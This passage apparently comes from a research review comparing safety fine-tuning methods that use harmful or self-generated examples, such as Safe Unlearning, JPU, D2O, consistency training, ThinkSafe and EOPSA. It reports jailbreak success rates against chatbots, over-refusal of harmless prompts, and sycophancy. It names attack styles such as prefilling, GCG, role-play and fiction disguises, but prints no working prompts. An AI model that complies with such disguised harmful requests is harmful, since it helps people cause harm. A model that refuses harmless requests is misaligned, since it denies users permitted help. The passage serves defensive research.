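The third column is less reassuring than the ASR because it shows that someone who tried all 20 jailbreaks would get at least one unsafe answer to 45% of the questions from Vicuna and 70% from Mistral. According to Zhang and colleagues, many of these answers only agree to help and give no harmful details. They don't count how many, so the rate of answers with harmful details is unknown.

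The revised paper adds three Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters:

| Attack | Original models | SFT | Safe Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 43–46% | 23–40% | 0.2–0.6% |
| GCG | 53–65% | 62–64% | 1–5% |
| Prefilling | 75–90% | 76–91% | 0% |

MMLU scores changed by at most half a point. The prefilling result is surprising because Zhao and colleagues found that NPO alone protected much less against that attack. Safe Unlearning also trains on refusals, but only at the start of a reply, and SFT on those refusals did nothing against prefilling in these experiments.

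The difference may come from how strongly each method suppressed harmful answers. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the perplexity of harmful answers rose from 1.9 to more than five billion. Zhao and colleagues' penalty would have faded long before that point. The two experiments also differ in models and data, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Training on only 20 questions cut Vicuna's attack success rate (ASR) on the unseen questions from 82.6% to 7.7%. Llama 2 Chat, which was trained on 100,000 safety examples, had an ASR of 38.0% on the same test, or 21.9% with a safety system prompt. The starting models differ, so this comparison doesn't measure the value of each example. Zhang and colleagues also found that using many harmful answers, such as 100, helped.

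### The ripple effect

To measure how far the suppression spread, Zhang and colleagues calculated Vicuna's perplexity on harmful answers to the unseen questions. It was 3.4 before training, 3.8 after SFT and about 110,000 after Safe Unlearning. Safe Unlearning thus reduced the typical probability of a token in these answers from about 30% to less than one in 100,000, although the training data contained neither the questions nor the answers.

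Suppressing harmful answers more strongly did not always make the model safer. Gradient ascent with a capped penalty raised their perplexity to 860 million, but its attack success rate was 6.1%, slightly worse than Safe Unlearning's 4.4%.

The effect is clearer in the probabilities of individual words, which show that training made a stock phrase improbable in harmful answers while leaving it available elsewhere. In an answer to an unseen harmful question, the probability of one word in "Here are a few ways" fell from 0.42 to about one in 100 billion. In an answer about unusual Christmas traditions, the probability of "Here" in a similar phrase fell only from 0.950 to 0.934.

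Zhang and colleagues attribute the ripple effect to similarities among harmful answers. Many open with the same eager phrases. They also share steps, such as using a disguise or a fake ID, which can serve in several crimes. The model also seems to represent them similarly. When the researchers plotted the model's hidden embeddings of answers with the questions removed, harmful answers formed a separate group from helpful answers to harmless questions.

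By contrast, plain harmful questions formed one group in the plot, but adding a jailbreak moved them elsewhere. This could explain why SFT fails here. SFT teaches the model to refuse questions that look harmful, and a jailbreak changes how the question looks much more than it changes the answer.

The plots are weak evidence on their own because the harmless answers were about harmless subjects, so the two groups could differ in subject as much as in harmfulness. Including harmless answers about harmful subjects, such as how to prevent theft, would help distinguish the effect of subject from that of harmfulness.

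Some of the increase in perplexity may come from suppressing one model's habits of phrasing, because the same uncensored Llama wrote both the training answers and the answers used to measure perplexity. The ASR doesn't have this problem, because the classifier judged answers written by the trained chatbots.

Shared opening phrases probably aren't the whole explanation either. Prefilling supplies the opening of the answer, yet it never succeeded against the Qwen models, so the suppression must have affected later parts of the answers too.

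If this explanation is right, the ripple effect should also be weak where harmful answers have little in common. Two sets of instructions for the same weapon usually list similar materials and steps, but two articles denying the scale of a historical atrocity can rely on entirely different arguments. Zhang and colleagues found that requests for persuasive articles were harder to defend against, but the reason could instead be that such articles resemble ordinary essays, which *L<sub>g</sub>* trains the model to keep writing.

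A stronger test would compare topic pairs whose answers share many steps with pairs whose answers share almost none. If suppression spread equally well in both cases, shared steps would not be the cause. Another test would penalise *harmless* answers written in the same eager style. If that protected the model just as well, the ripple effect would have more to do with style than with harmful content.

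### DPO with a small β

Zhang and colleagues also found that DPO behaves like suppression when β is small. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.1, a pair keeps influencing training until the gap between the two responses' shifts in log-probability reaches about 460 instead of 46. If the whole gap came from making a 100-token harmful answer less likely, each token would become 99% less likely instead of 37%.

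A small β doesn't protect the refusal, however. In early trials, DPO often made refusals less likely as well, and the models responded to jailbreaks with nonsense. This is another case of likelihood displacement, which Safe Unlearning counters directly with a separate refusal loss.

### Suppressed or removed?

Zhang and colleagues say their method removes harmful knowledge. Perplexity and ASR can't establish that, because a model may give an answer almost no probability and still store the facts behind it. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that current unlearning methods largely hide hazardous knowledge instead of erasing it from a model's parameters.

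The later paper *SafeLLM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes stronger claims. It reports "irreversible forgetting" from a method that locates and neutralises the parts of a network responsible for harmful text, and better protection than SFT or DPO. But a lower attack success rate, even on unfamiliar attacks, shows only that the model no longer gives the harmful answers under those conditions.

Suppression may be enough for a chatbot that a company hosts and monitors, but it is less reassuring for a model with public weights.

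### JPU: training on the model's current failures

Safe Unlearning trains on the same questions and answers throughout. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) argue in *JPU* that a fixed dataset misses weaknesses that remain or appear as the model changes. Their method, Jailbreak Path Unlearning, repeatedly checks which prompts the current model is unlikely to refuse and trains on those.

JPU combines three losses. The first trains the model to give a standard refusal, the second moves its internal activations closer to those that accompany safe behaviour, and the third preserves its performance on ordinary text. The first two change only a small part of the network, chosen because it appears to contribute to the failures.

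JPU is on-policy in a looser sense than CRINGE's training loop. The current model determines which prompts it trains on, but JPU doesn't collect or penalise the harmful answers.

Wang and colleagues tested Safe Unlearning on two chat models that were already fairly safe. The ASR columns below show attack success rates on MIX-JAIL, their collection of 70,000 jailbreak prompts, and the last two columns show refusals of harmless XSTest prompts.

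| Training | ASR, Llama 2 7B | ASR, Llama 3 8B | Harmless refused, Llama 2 | Harmless refused, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.15% | 16.43% | 28.80% | 3.20% |
| Safe Unlearning | 13.45% | 15.65% | 27.78% | 5.44% |
| JPU | 4.44% | 12.20% | 22.40% | 1.60% |

MIX-JAIL favours JPU because it uses the same set of underlying questions as JPU's training. JPU also had the lowest ASR in most of the other tests, but on Llama 3 it did slightly worse than Safe Unlearning against one set of AutoDAN prompts (11.15% compared with 10.79%).

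The reductions in over-refusal are less certain. On Llama 3, the difference is four of the 250 harmless prompts. Unlike the rates for JPU and the original models, the rates for Safe Unlearning can't come from a whole number of refusals out of 250, so the researchers may have measured them differently.

Safe Unlearning also did much worse here than in its own paper and barely lowered Llama 3's MIX-JAIL score. The original models had less room for improvement than Vicuna and Mistral, and researchers often tune a rival method less carefully than their own. Even so, the result is a reason not to expect single-digit ASRs everywhere.

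Wang and colleagues tested whether fresh failures help by training Llama 2 with and without updating the collection of prompts. Three attacks consistently succeeded less often when the collection was updated, however varied it was initially. This is decent evidence for updating the prompts as the model changes, although doing so also exposes the model to more distinct prompts. A fixed collection with the same total number of distinct prompts would be a fairer comparison.

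### A penalty based on meaning

Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, left refusals out of the safety data. They started with base models, which have no chat training, and trained them on 20,000 ordinary instructions and up to 1,000 harmful answers. They generated the harmful answers with a copy of the same base model that they had tuned to follow instructions, and kept those that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged. These answers were therefore much closer to the model's own output than the ones in Safe Unlearning.

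Their loss penalises words similar in meaning to a harmful word, as well as the word itself. For each token of a harmful answer, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EMD}} = -\Big\lVert e_{\text{bad}} - \sum_w p_w\, e_w \Big\rVert^2$$

Here *e<sub>w</sub>* is a unit vector that represents the meaning of token *w*, and *p<sub>w</sub>* is the probability the model gives that token. The loss is based on earth mover's distance (EMD), which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. It falls as the model's average prediction moves away from the harmful token.

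Suppose "idiot" is (1, 0), "imbecile" is (0.8, 0.6) and "expert" is (0, 1). Moving all the model's probability from "idiot" to "imbecile" gives a loss of −0.4, while moving it to "expert" gives −2. Training therefore favours "expert", whereas under CRINGE either word would do.

The semantic loss worked well with little data. After training with this loss on 100 harmful answers, Llama 7B gave 5 harmful replies to 518 toxic test prompts. It gave 55 after training with a simpler penalty on the answers' likelihood, and 80 after training on 100 safe replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

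However, the small dataset needed a much stronger penalty. Lu and colleagues set the penalty's weight, λ, to 0.83 for 1,000 harmful answers and 9 for 100, so the total pressure on the model was about the same. Training on 100 answers also gave little protection in a separate attack test, where 63% of attacks succeeded, compared with 20% for 1,000 answers.

Leaving refusals out of the safety data did not prevent over-refusal, so examples of refusals can't be the only cause. As the models became safer, they refused more harmless XSTest prompts, at about the same rate as models trained on safe replies.

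### Answers in other languages

Lu and colleagues tried to reduce the over-refusal by adding 3,335 harmless prompts that contained words from the toxic ones. A question about how to "kill" a computer process is a prompt of this type. Another language model, Mixtral, wrote helpful answers to the added prompts.

With these examples in the data, Llama 7B became less safe than before under both penalties. When the researchers raised λ to compensate, it began answering in languages other than English, which had not happened in their earlier experiments. They blame the added examples, citing other research on the damage AI-generated training data can cause.

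That explanation seems incomplete, because a language model also wrote the Alpaca answers used in every run. A conflict between the two kinds of training may matter more. The added examples rewarded helpful answers to prompts with toxic words, while the penalty discouraged such answers when the prompt was truly toxic, and neither loss specified what to write instead. Text in another language would avoid the penalised English words without being a refusal.

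Raising λ by the same amount while training on the original data would show whether the added examples were needed for the failure. Adding refusals of the toxic prompts to the training data, as Safe Unlearning does, would show whether the model switched languages because it had no acceptable reply to give.

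## Using the model's own outputs as good examples instead: D2O, consistency training and ThinkSafe

Developers can often get an acceptable reply to a toxic prompt from the model itself. A model that answers a disguised request may refuse the same request when it is stated plainly. If it complies with the plain request too, it may still refuse if instructed to. Four methods from 2024 to 2026 collect these better replies and train the model to give them without the plain wording or the added instruction. D2O also penalises harmful replies from a dataset, while consistency training, ThinkSafe and EOPSA use no negative examples.

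### D2O: eleven of the model's replies against one harmful reply

In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) found that the replies people preferred in the datasets they examined were only slightly less harmful than the ones they rejected, and some of the preferred replies were toxic. DPO makes the preferred reply more likely even when it is harmful. Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O) therefore discards the preferred replies. It keeps the rejected ones as negative examples and contrasts each with several samples from the model being trained.

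With the settings in the main experiment, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D2O}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Delta_i - \Delta_l\right)\right)\right]$$

This is the DPO loss, except that the average shift of *K* samples replaces the shift of a single chosen response. Duan and colleagues used 11 samples per prompt and set β to 0.1.

The average protects against an occasional harmful sample. Suppose training has raised the log-probabilities of ten safe samples by 20 each, and lowered those of one harmful sample and the dataset's harmful reply by 20 each. Ordinary DPO would pair each of the 11 samples with the harmful reply separately. The pairs with safe samples would each have a weight of only 0.018, because the gap is already wide, while the pair with the harmful sample would have a weight of 0.5. About three quarters of the upward push would therefore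 go to the harmful sample. D2O weights all 11 samples equally, so the harmful one gets an eleventh of the push.

D2O still needs most of the samples to be harmless. Alpaca 7B, the chatbot in the main experiment, was not safe enough to ensure this, so Duan and colleagues added instructions, including moral ones, when sampling. They trained Alpaca on about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Two reward models scored harmfulness and helpfulness, and GPT-4 compared each model's replies with the original Alpaca's.

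| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Wins against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Alpaca | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| DPO on the dataset's pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| DPO with the model's samples as chosen responses | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |
| D2O, samples drawn without instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |
| Harmful replies only | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |

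The second kind of DPO used the same data as D2O, so the gap between −2.97 and −4.27 measures the effect of averaging. Averaging made the chatbot less harmful but also less helpful. The gain from replacing the human-preferred replies is harder to interpret, because there were also 11 times as many of the model's samples.

The instructions mattered more than the loss. Without them, D2O barely improved on the original chatbot. Drawing fresh samples during training made little difference. Drawing every sample before training gave a harmfulness score of −4.21, but the standard run had also drawn most of its samples in advance.

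The reward model for harmfulness was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, so it may share quirks with the training data. Two people also rated replies to 200 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They too found D2O's replies less harmful than those from the original Alpaca and from a model trained with DPO on the full dataset.

### Consistency training: the plain prompt's answer for the disguised prompt

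Consistency training gets better replies by removing the text that disguises a request, whereas D2O adds an instruction. A model may refuse a direct request for help with a bomb but comply when asked for realistic fiction about building one. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Google models to answer the disguised prompt as they had answered the plain one.

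Their main method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), is SFT with a particular source of examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{plain}} \mid x_{\text{disguised}})\right]$$

Here *y*<sub>plain</sub> is the model's own reply to the plain request, sampled just before training. The requests came from HarmBench, and the disguises included role-play, text added before or after the request, and long lists of harmless requests with a harmful one among them. Irpan and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model. The model therefore trains on prompts where it failed, but its harmful answers never enter the loss.

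In the DPO comparison, the loss does include the model's actual answer to the jailbreak, as the rejected response, with the refusal as the chosen one. This is contrastive fine-tuning on direct samples. The BCT models were trained towards the same kind of self-written refusal, but without a penalty on the jailbroken answer. Comparing the two is one of the few direct tests of what the negative examples add.

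The table shows three of the five models. The first two columns give attack success rates on two sets of jailbroken requests, and the last two give the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered. "Older model's answers" means SFT on replies from the previous generation of models.

| Model and training | ASR, ClearHarm | ASR, WildguardTest | Answered, XSTest | Answered, WildJailbreak |
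|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, original | 88.8% | 51.4% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, BCT | 33.7% | 20.3% | 86.0% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B, DPO | 20.8% | 23.6% | 86.0% | 91.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B, older model's answers | 3.9% | 18.7% | 83.7% | 81.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B, original | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, BCT | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B, DPO | 5.6% | 14.1% | 86.0% | 76.2% |
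| Gemma 3 27B, older model's answers | 6.1% | 17.4% | 83.3% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

BCT stopped most of the attacks that had previously succeeded, without penalising any outputs. Adding a penalty, as DPO does, helped on Gemma 3 27B and made almost no difference on Gemini. All five models answered fewer of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts after DPO than after BCT, by 1 to 13 points. The test included only 105 of these prompts, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. XSTest showed no consistent pattern.

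DPO's extra safety and refusals could both come from stronger training. For each method, Irpan and colleagues picked the learning rate with the best balance of safety and helpfulness on other prompts, and they note that some milder BCT settings caused fewer refusals. A fairer test would compare over-refusal between BCT and DPO models with equal attack success rates. Irpan and colleagues also trained only on refusals, and they expect that adding answers to harmless prompts that look dangerous would reduce over-refusal.

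The test mixed jailbreaks from the training data with new ones, so the ASRs are low partly because the model had already seen some of the jailbreaks. Even so, BCT, which pairs refusals with jailbreak prompts, did far better than refusal training on only plain questions, which Safe Unlearning tested on Vicuna.

Irpan and colleagues also tried matching the model's internal activations on the two prompts instead of its replies. On Gemini, this led to a higher average ASR than BCT (38.1% versus 5.7%), but the model answered more of the harmless prompts (88.3% versus 75.5%).

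Both versions depend on the model behaving well when a request is not disguised. If the model answers the plain request harmfully, consistency training will teach it to answer the disguised versions harmfully too. The filter on the training data prevents this, but it also excludes the requests the model handles worst.

### Fresh and stale answers

Irpan and colleagues give two reasons for preferring fresh answers from the current model to a stored dataset. The stored answers may follow rules that the developer has since changed. They may also come from an older, weaker model, in which case imitating them would make the new model worse.

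The evidence on the second point is mixed. After jailbreak training, Gemma 3 27B scored 82.7% on MMLU with fresh answers and 81.1% with answers from Gemma 2. The smaller Gemma 3 showed the same gap (65.9% against 64.3%). Gemini's gap was half a point, which is within the margin of error.

The safety results don't consistently favour fresh answers. Training Gemma 3 4B on Gemma 2's refusals cut its ClearHarm ASR to 3.9%, while training it on its own refusals cut it only to 33.7%. The Gemma 2 models were more prone to refuse before training, answering only about 70% to 74% of the harmless XSTest prompts, so their refusals may have made Gemma 3 4B more cautious too. On Gemini, training on the older model's answers gave weaker protection but also fewer needless refusals.

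In an experiment on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, the stored answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. Training on them lowered Gemini's MMLU score from 90.3% to 66.4%, while training on fresh answers lowered it only to 89.1%. Fresh answers therefore seem to matter most when the stored ones come from a model far behind the one being trained. But GPT-3.5 Turbo also came from a different company, so its style may have contributed to the drop.

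### A failed attempt with NPO

Irpan and colleagues also tried NPO, which had done well in another group's experiments. They report that "after much tuning" they could not get it to work well on their benchmarks, and they left it out of their results.

Researchers seldom publish failures like this. DOOR and Safe Unlearning report favourable results for NPO-style penalties, but both propose methods that include one. The negative result is therefore useful, but without scores the reader can't tell whether NPO left the models unsafe, reduced their replies to gibberish or made them refuse everything. Each of these problems would need a different fix.

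The version Irpan and colleagues tried had no "safe set", which presumably means that it used harmful examples without good ones. Safe Unlearning needed both refusals and ordinary examples to work. Duan and colleagues tested training on harmful replies alone, using a loss that matches NPO's apart from a constant, and it did much worse than D2O. DPO also penalized the model's harmful replies in Irpan and colleagues' experiments, and it worked. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against using a penalty alone than against using negative examples in general.

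### ThinkSafe: refusals written under instruction

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Training a model to do this can make it less safe, and retraining it on safe answers from a larger model can weaken its reasoning. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) instead retrain the model on safe answers it wrote itself.

ThinkSafe puts a short instruction before each harmful request, telling the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. The model then writes its reasoning and a refusal, and Llama Guard 3 removes any reply it classifies as unsafe. SFT trains the model to give the same reasoning and refusal without the instruction. For harmless requests, the model trains on its ordinary answers. Kim and Lee's control token did the reverse.

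A short proof explains the appeal of the model's own refusals. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a target distribution *r* is from the model's current one, *p*:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(r \,\|\, p) = \sum_y r(y)\log\frac{r(y)}{p(y)}$$

Suppose the model answers a harmful request with refusal A 6% of the time, refusal B 3%, refusal C 1% and a harmful answer the other 90%. Filtering out the harmful answers leaves A, B and C in the ratio 6:3:1. That mixture has a divergence from the model's original distribution of −ln 0.10, or 2.30, the smallest possible for any target made up only of these refusals. If a teacher always writes C, the divergence is −ln 0.01, or 4.61.

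The instruction changes the mixture of refusals, so ThinkSafe's targets for harmful requests are not exactly the closest. Lee and colleagues also point out that a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee a better model. Still, when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on answers written by a DeepSeek model of similar size instead of its own, its average reasoning score fell by 22.6 points.

The results below cover five of the seven models in the main experiment. Each cell shows the figure before and after training.

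| Model | Harmful replies, HarmBench | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 68.4% → 40.4% | 5.2% → 6.4% | 45.0% → 44.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 38.2% → 9.6% | 0.8% → 2.8% | 74.5% → 77.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.1% → 9.1% | 0.4% → 1.2% | 76.1% → 78.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 67.3% → 53.0% | 0.0% → 1.2% | 53.8% → 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 52.3% → 27.1% | 0.4% → 1.6% | 67.7% → 67.6% |

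ThinkSafe preserved reasoning and caused little over-refusal, but the smallest models still gave harmful replies to about half of the requests. On the 8B DeepSeek model, STAR-1, which trains on 1,000 examples from a larger teacher, lowered the harmful rate further than ThinkSafe did, to 21.3%, but the resulting model refused 12% of the harmless prompts and its reasoning score fell to 64.5%.

Llama Guard 3 both filtered the training data and scored the test replies, a weakness that CRINGE's main results share. Lee and colleagues repeated the training with a different filter, WildGuard, and got nearly the same scores, which makes it less likely that the models had only learned to pass one classifier. In any case, the filter removed only 4.8% of the smallest Qwen model's replies to harmful requests and 0.35% of the 4B model's.

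To show that the instruction was necessary, they also trained on replies sampled without it. They drew five replies per prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. The 8B Qwen model became no safer. But this test was almost certain to fail, because the rule keeps mainly prompts the model already handles well. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time is kept only 3% of the time. Keeping any prompt with at least one safe reply would have been a stronger comparison.

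ThinkSafe is also fast, since the model writes the data only once. On Qwen3 0.6B, the whole process took 3.05 hours, compared with 21.3 hours of training for GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The ThinkSafe model was safer than the GRPO model but scored about two points lower on reasoning. On-policy self-distillation took 37.2 hours and produced a model that was slightly safer than ThinkSafe's and matched GRPO's reasoning score.

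### EOPSA: correcting the model inside its own reply

On-policy self-distillation also uses an instruction to refuse, but the model doesn't copy finished refusals. It replies to the harmful request without the instruction. At each token of that reply, a teacher, which is a copy of the model that is given the instruction, computes next-token probabilities, and training moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's. Training therefore adjusts the model's predictions within text it actually writes, including unsafe text.

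Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, identify two kinds of waste in this procedure. One is that the teacher becomes less able to help as an unsafe reply gets longer. They measure this with a "teacher rescue rate", the share of cases in which the teacher can continue the model's own opening and still produce a safe reply. EOPSA limits replies to 128, 256 or 1,024 tokens, choosing the longest limit with a rescue rate of at least 75%. In the run they plot, the limit rose from 128 to 1,024 after 50 training steps.

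The other waste comes from differences in style. About 8% of tokens account for 80% of the total divergence between model and teacher, and most of those tokens have no bearing on safety. EOPSA keeps a token only if it matches word lists for three kinds of change: a turn away from complying ("The" becomes "But"), a move from doing the task to examining it ("make" becomes "check"), or an explicit mention of risk ("illegal"). With *K* as the set of tokens it keeps and *c* as the instruction, the loss for one reply is

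$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EOPSA}} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{t \in K} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t}) \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The table compares it with the two earlier methods. The first column shows the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful reply, averaged over four tests and calculated from the defence rates Liu and colleagues report.

| Model and training | Successful harmful prompts | Harmless prompts refused | Average reasoning score |
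|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, original | 45.6% | 0.2% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, ThinkSafe | 20.5% | 2.6% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, self-distillation | 16.5% | 6.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, EOPSA | 8.9% | 6.2% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, original | 54.8% | 1.4% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, ThinkSafe | 29.6% | 4.2% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, self-distillation | 24.4% | 5.4% | 66.1% |
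| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, EOPSA | 3.9% | 14.6% | 66.7% |

EOPSA was the safest of these methods, but its DeepSeek model refused one in seven harmless prompts. On the Qwen model, the word lists helped more than the length limit. With self-distillation alone, 16.5% of harmful prompts succeeded. Adding only the word lists lowered this to 10.8%, and adding only the length limit lowered it to 13.9%. Training only on changes such as "make" to "check" lowered it to 10.7%, even though fewer than one token qualified per two replies on average.

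EOPSA trains on roughly 1% as many tokens as ordinary self-distillation, but it cuts generation time by only 49% and training time by 28%. The model still has to generate and process each reply before the word lists can filter out most of the tokens.

Liu and colleagues got the ThinkSafe figures by running the method themselves. In their HarmBench tests, Qwen3 1.7B gave harmful replies 2.5% of the time after ThinkSafe training, compared with 28.7% in Lee and colleagues' tests. The two papers' rates for the original model were closer (42.5% and 52.7%), so differences in scoring alone may not explain the gap. It is therefore safer to compare results within each paper than between the two.

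### What training on good replies leaves alone

SFT on a good reply, such as a refusal, is stable because the training step shrinks towards zero as the reply's probability approaches one. The loss also raises that probability directly, which prevents the kind of displacement that Razin and colleagues found. BCT and ThinkSafe can therefore run without a reference model or a carefully tuned penalty.

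But like ordinary refusal training, BCT and ThinkSafe neither single out harmful replies nor train the model partway through a harmful answer. These gaps may help explain why DPO did better than BCT against jailbreaks on Gemma 3 27B and why ThinkSafe's smallest models remained so unsafe, although small models may also be worse at recognising harm.

EOPSA's loss falls between the two approaches. A step of size one changes each token's logit by the teacher's probability for that token minus the model's. If the model gives "First" a probability of 0.7 partway through a harmful answer and the teacher gives it 0.1, the logit falls by 0.6. The loss therefore pushes down harmful continuations that have a high probability under the model, until the model's probability matches the teacher's. Its weakness is that the teacher may also give a harmful continuation a high probability once the unsafe text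 is long enough.

ThinkSafe could be extended with little extra work to test whether negative examples help. The model would answer each harmful request once with the instruction and once without it, and a classifier would label both answers. Where the answer without the instruction was harmful, the two would form a preference pair. One copy of the model would then be trained with SFT on the refusals and another with DPO on the pairs. Comparing the two copies at equal rates of over-refusal would show whether training on the harmful answers adds any benefit.
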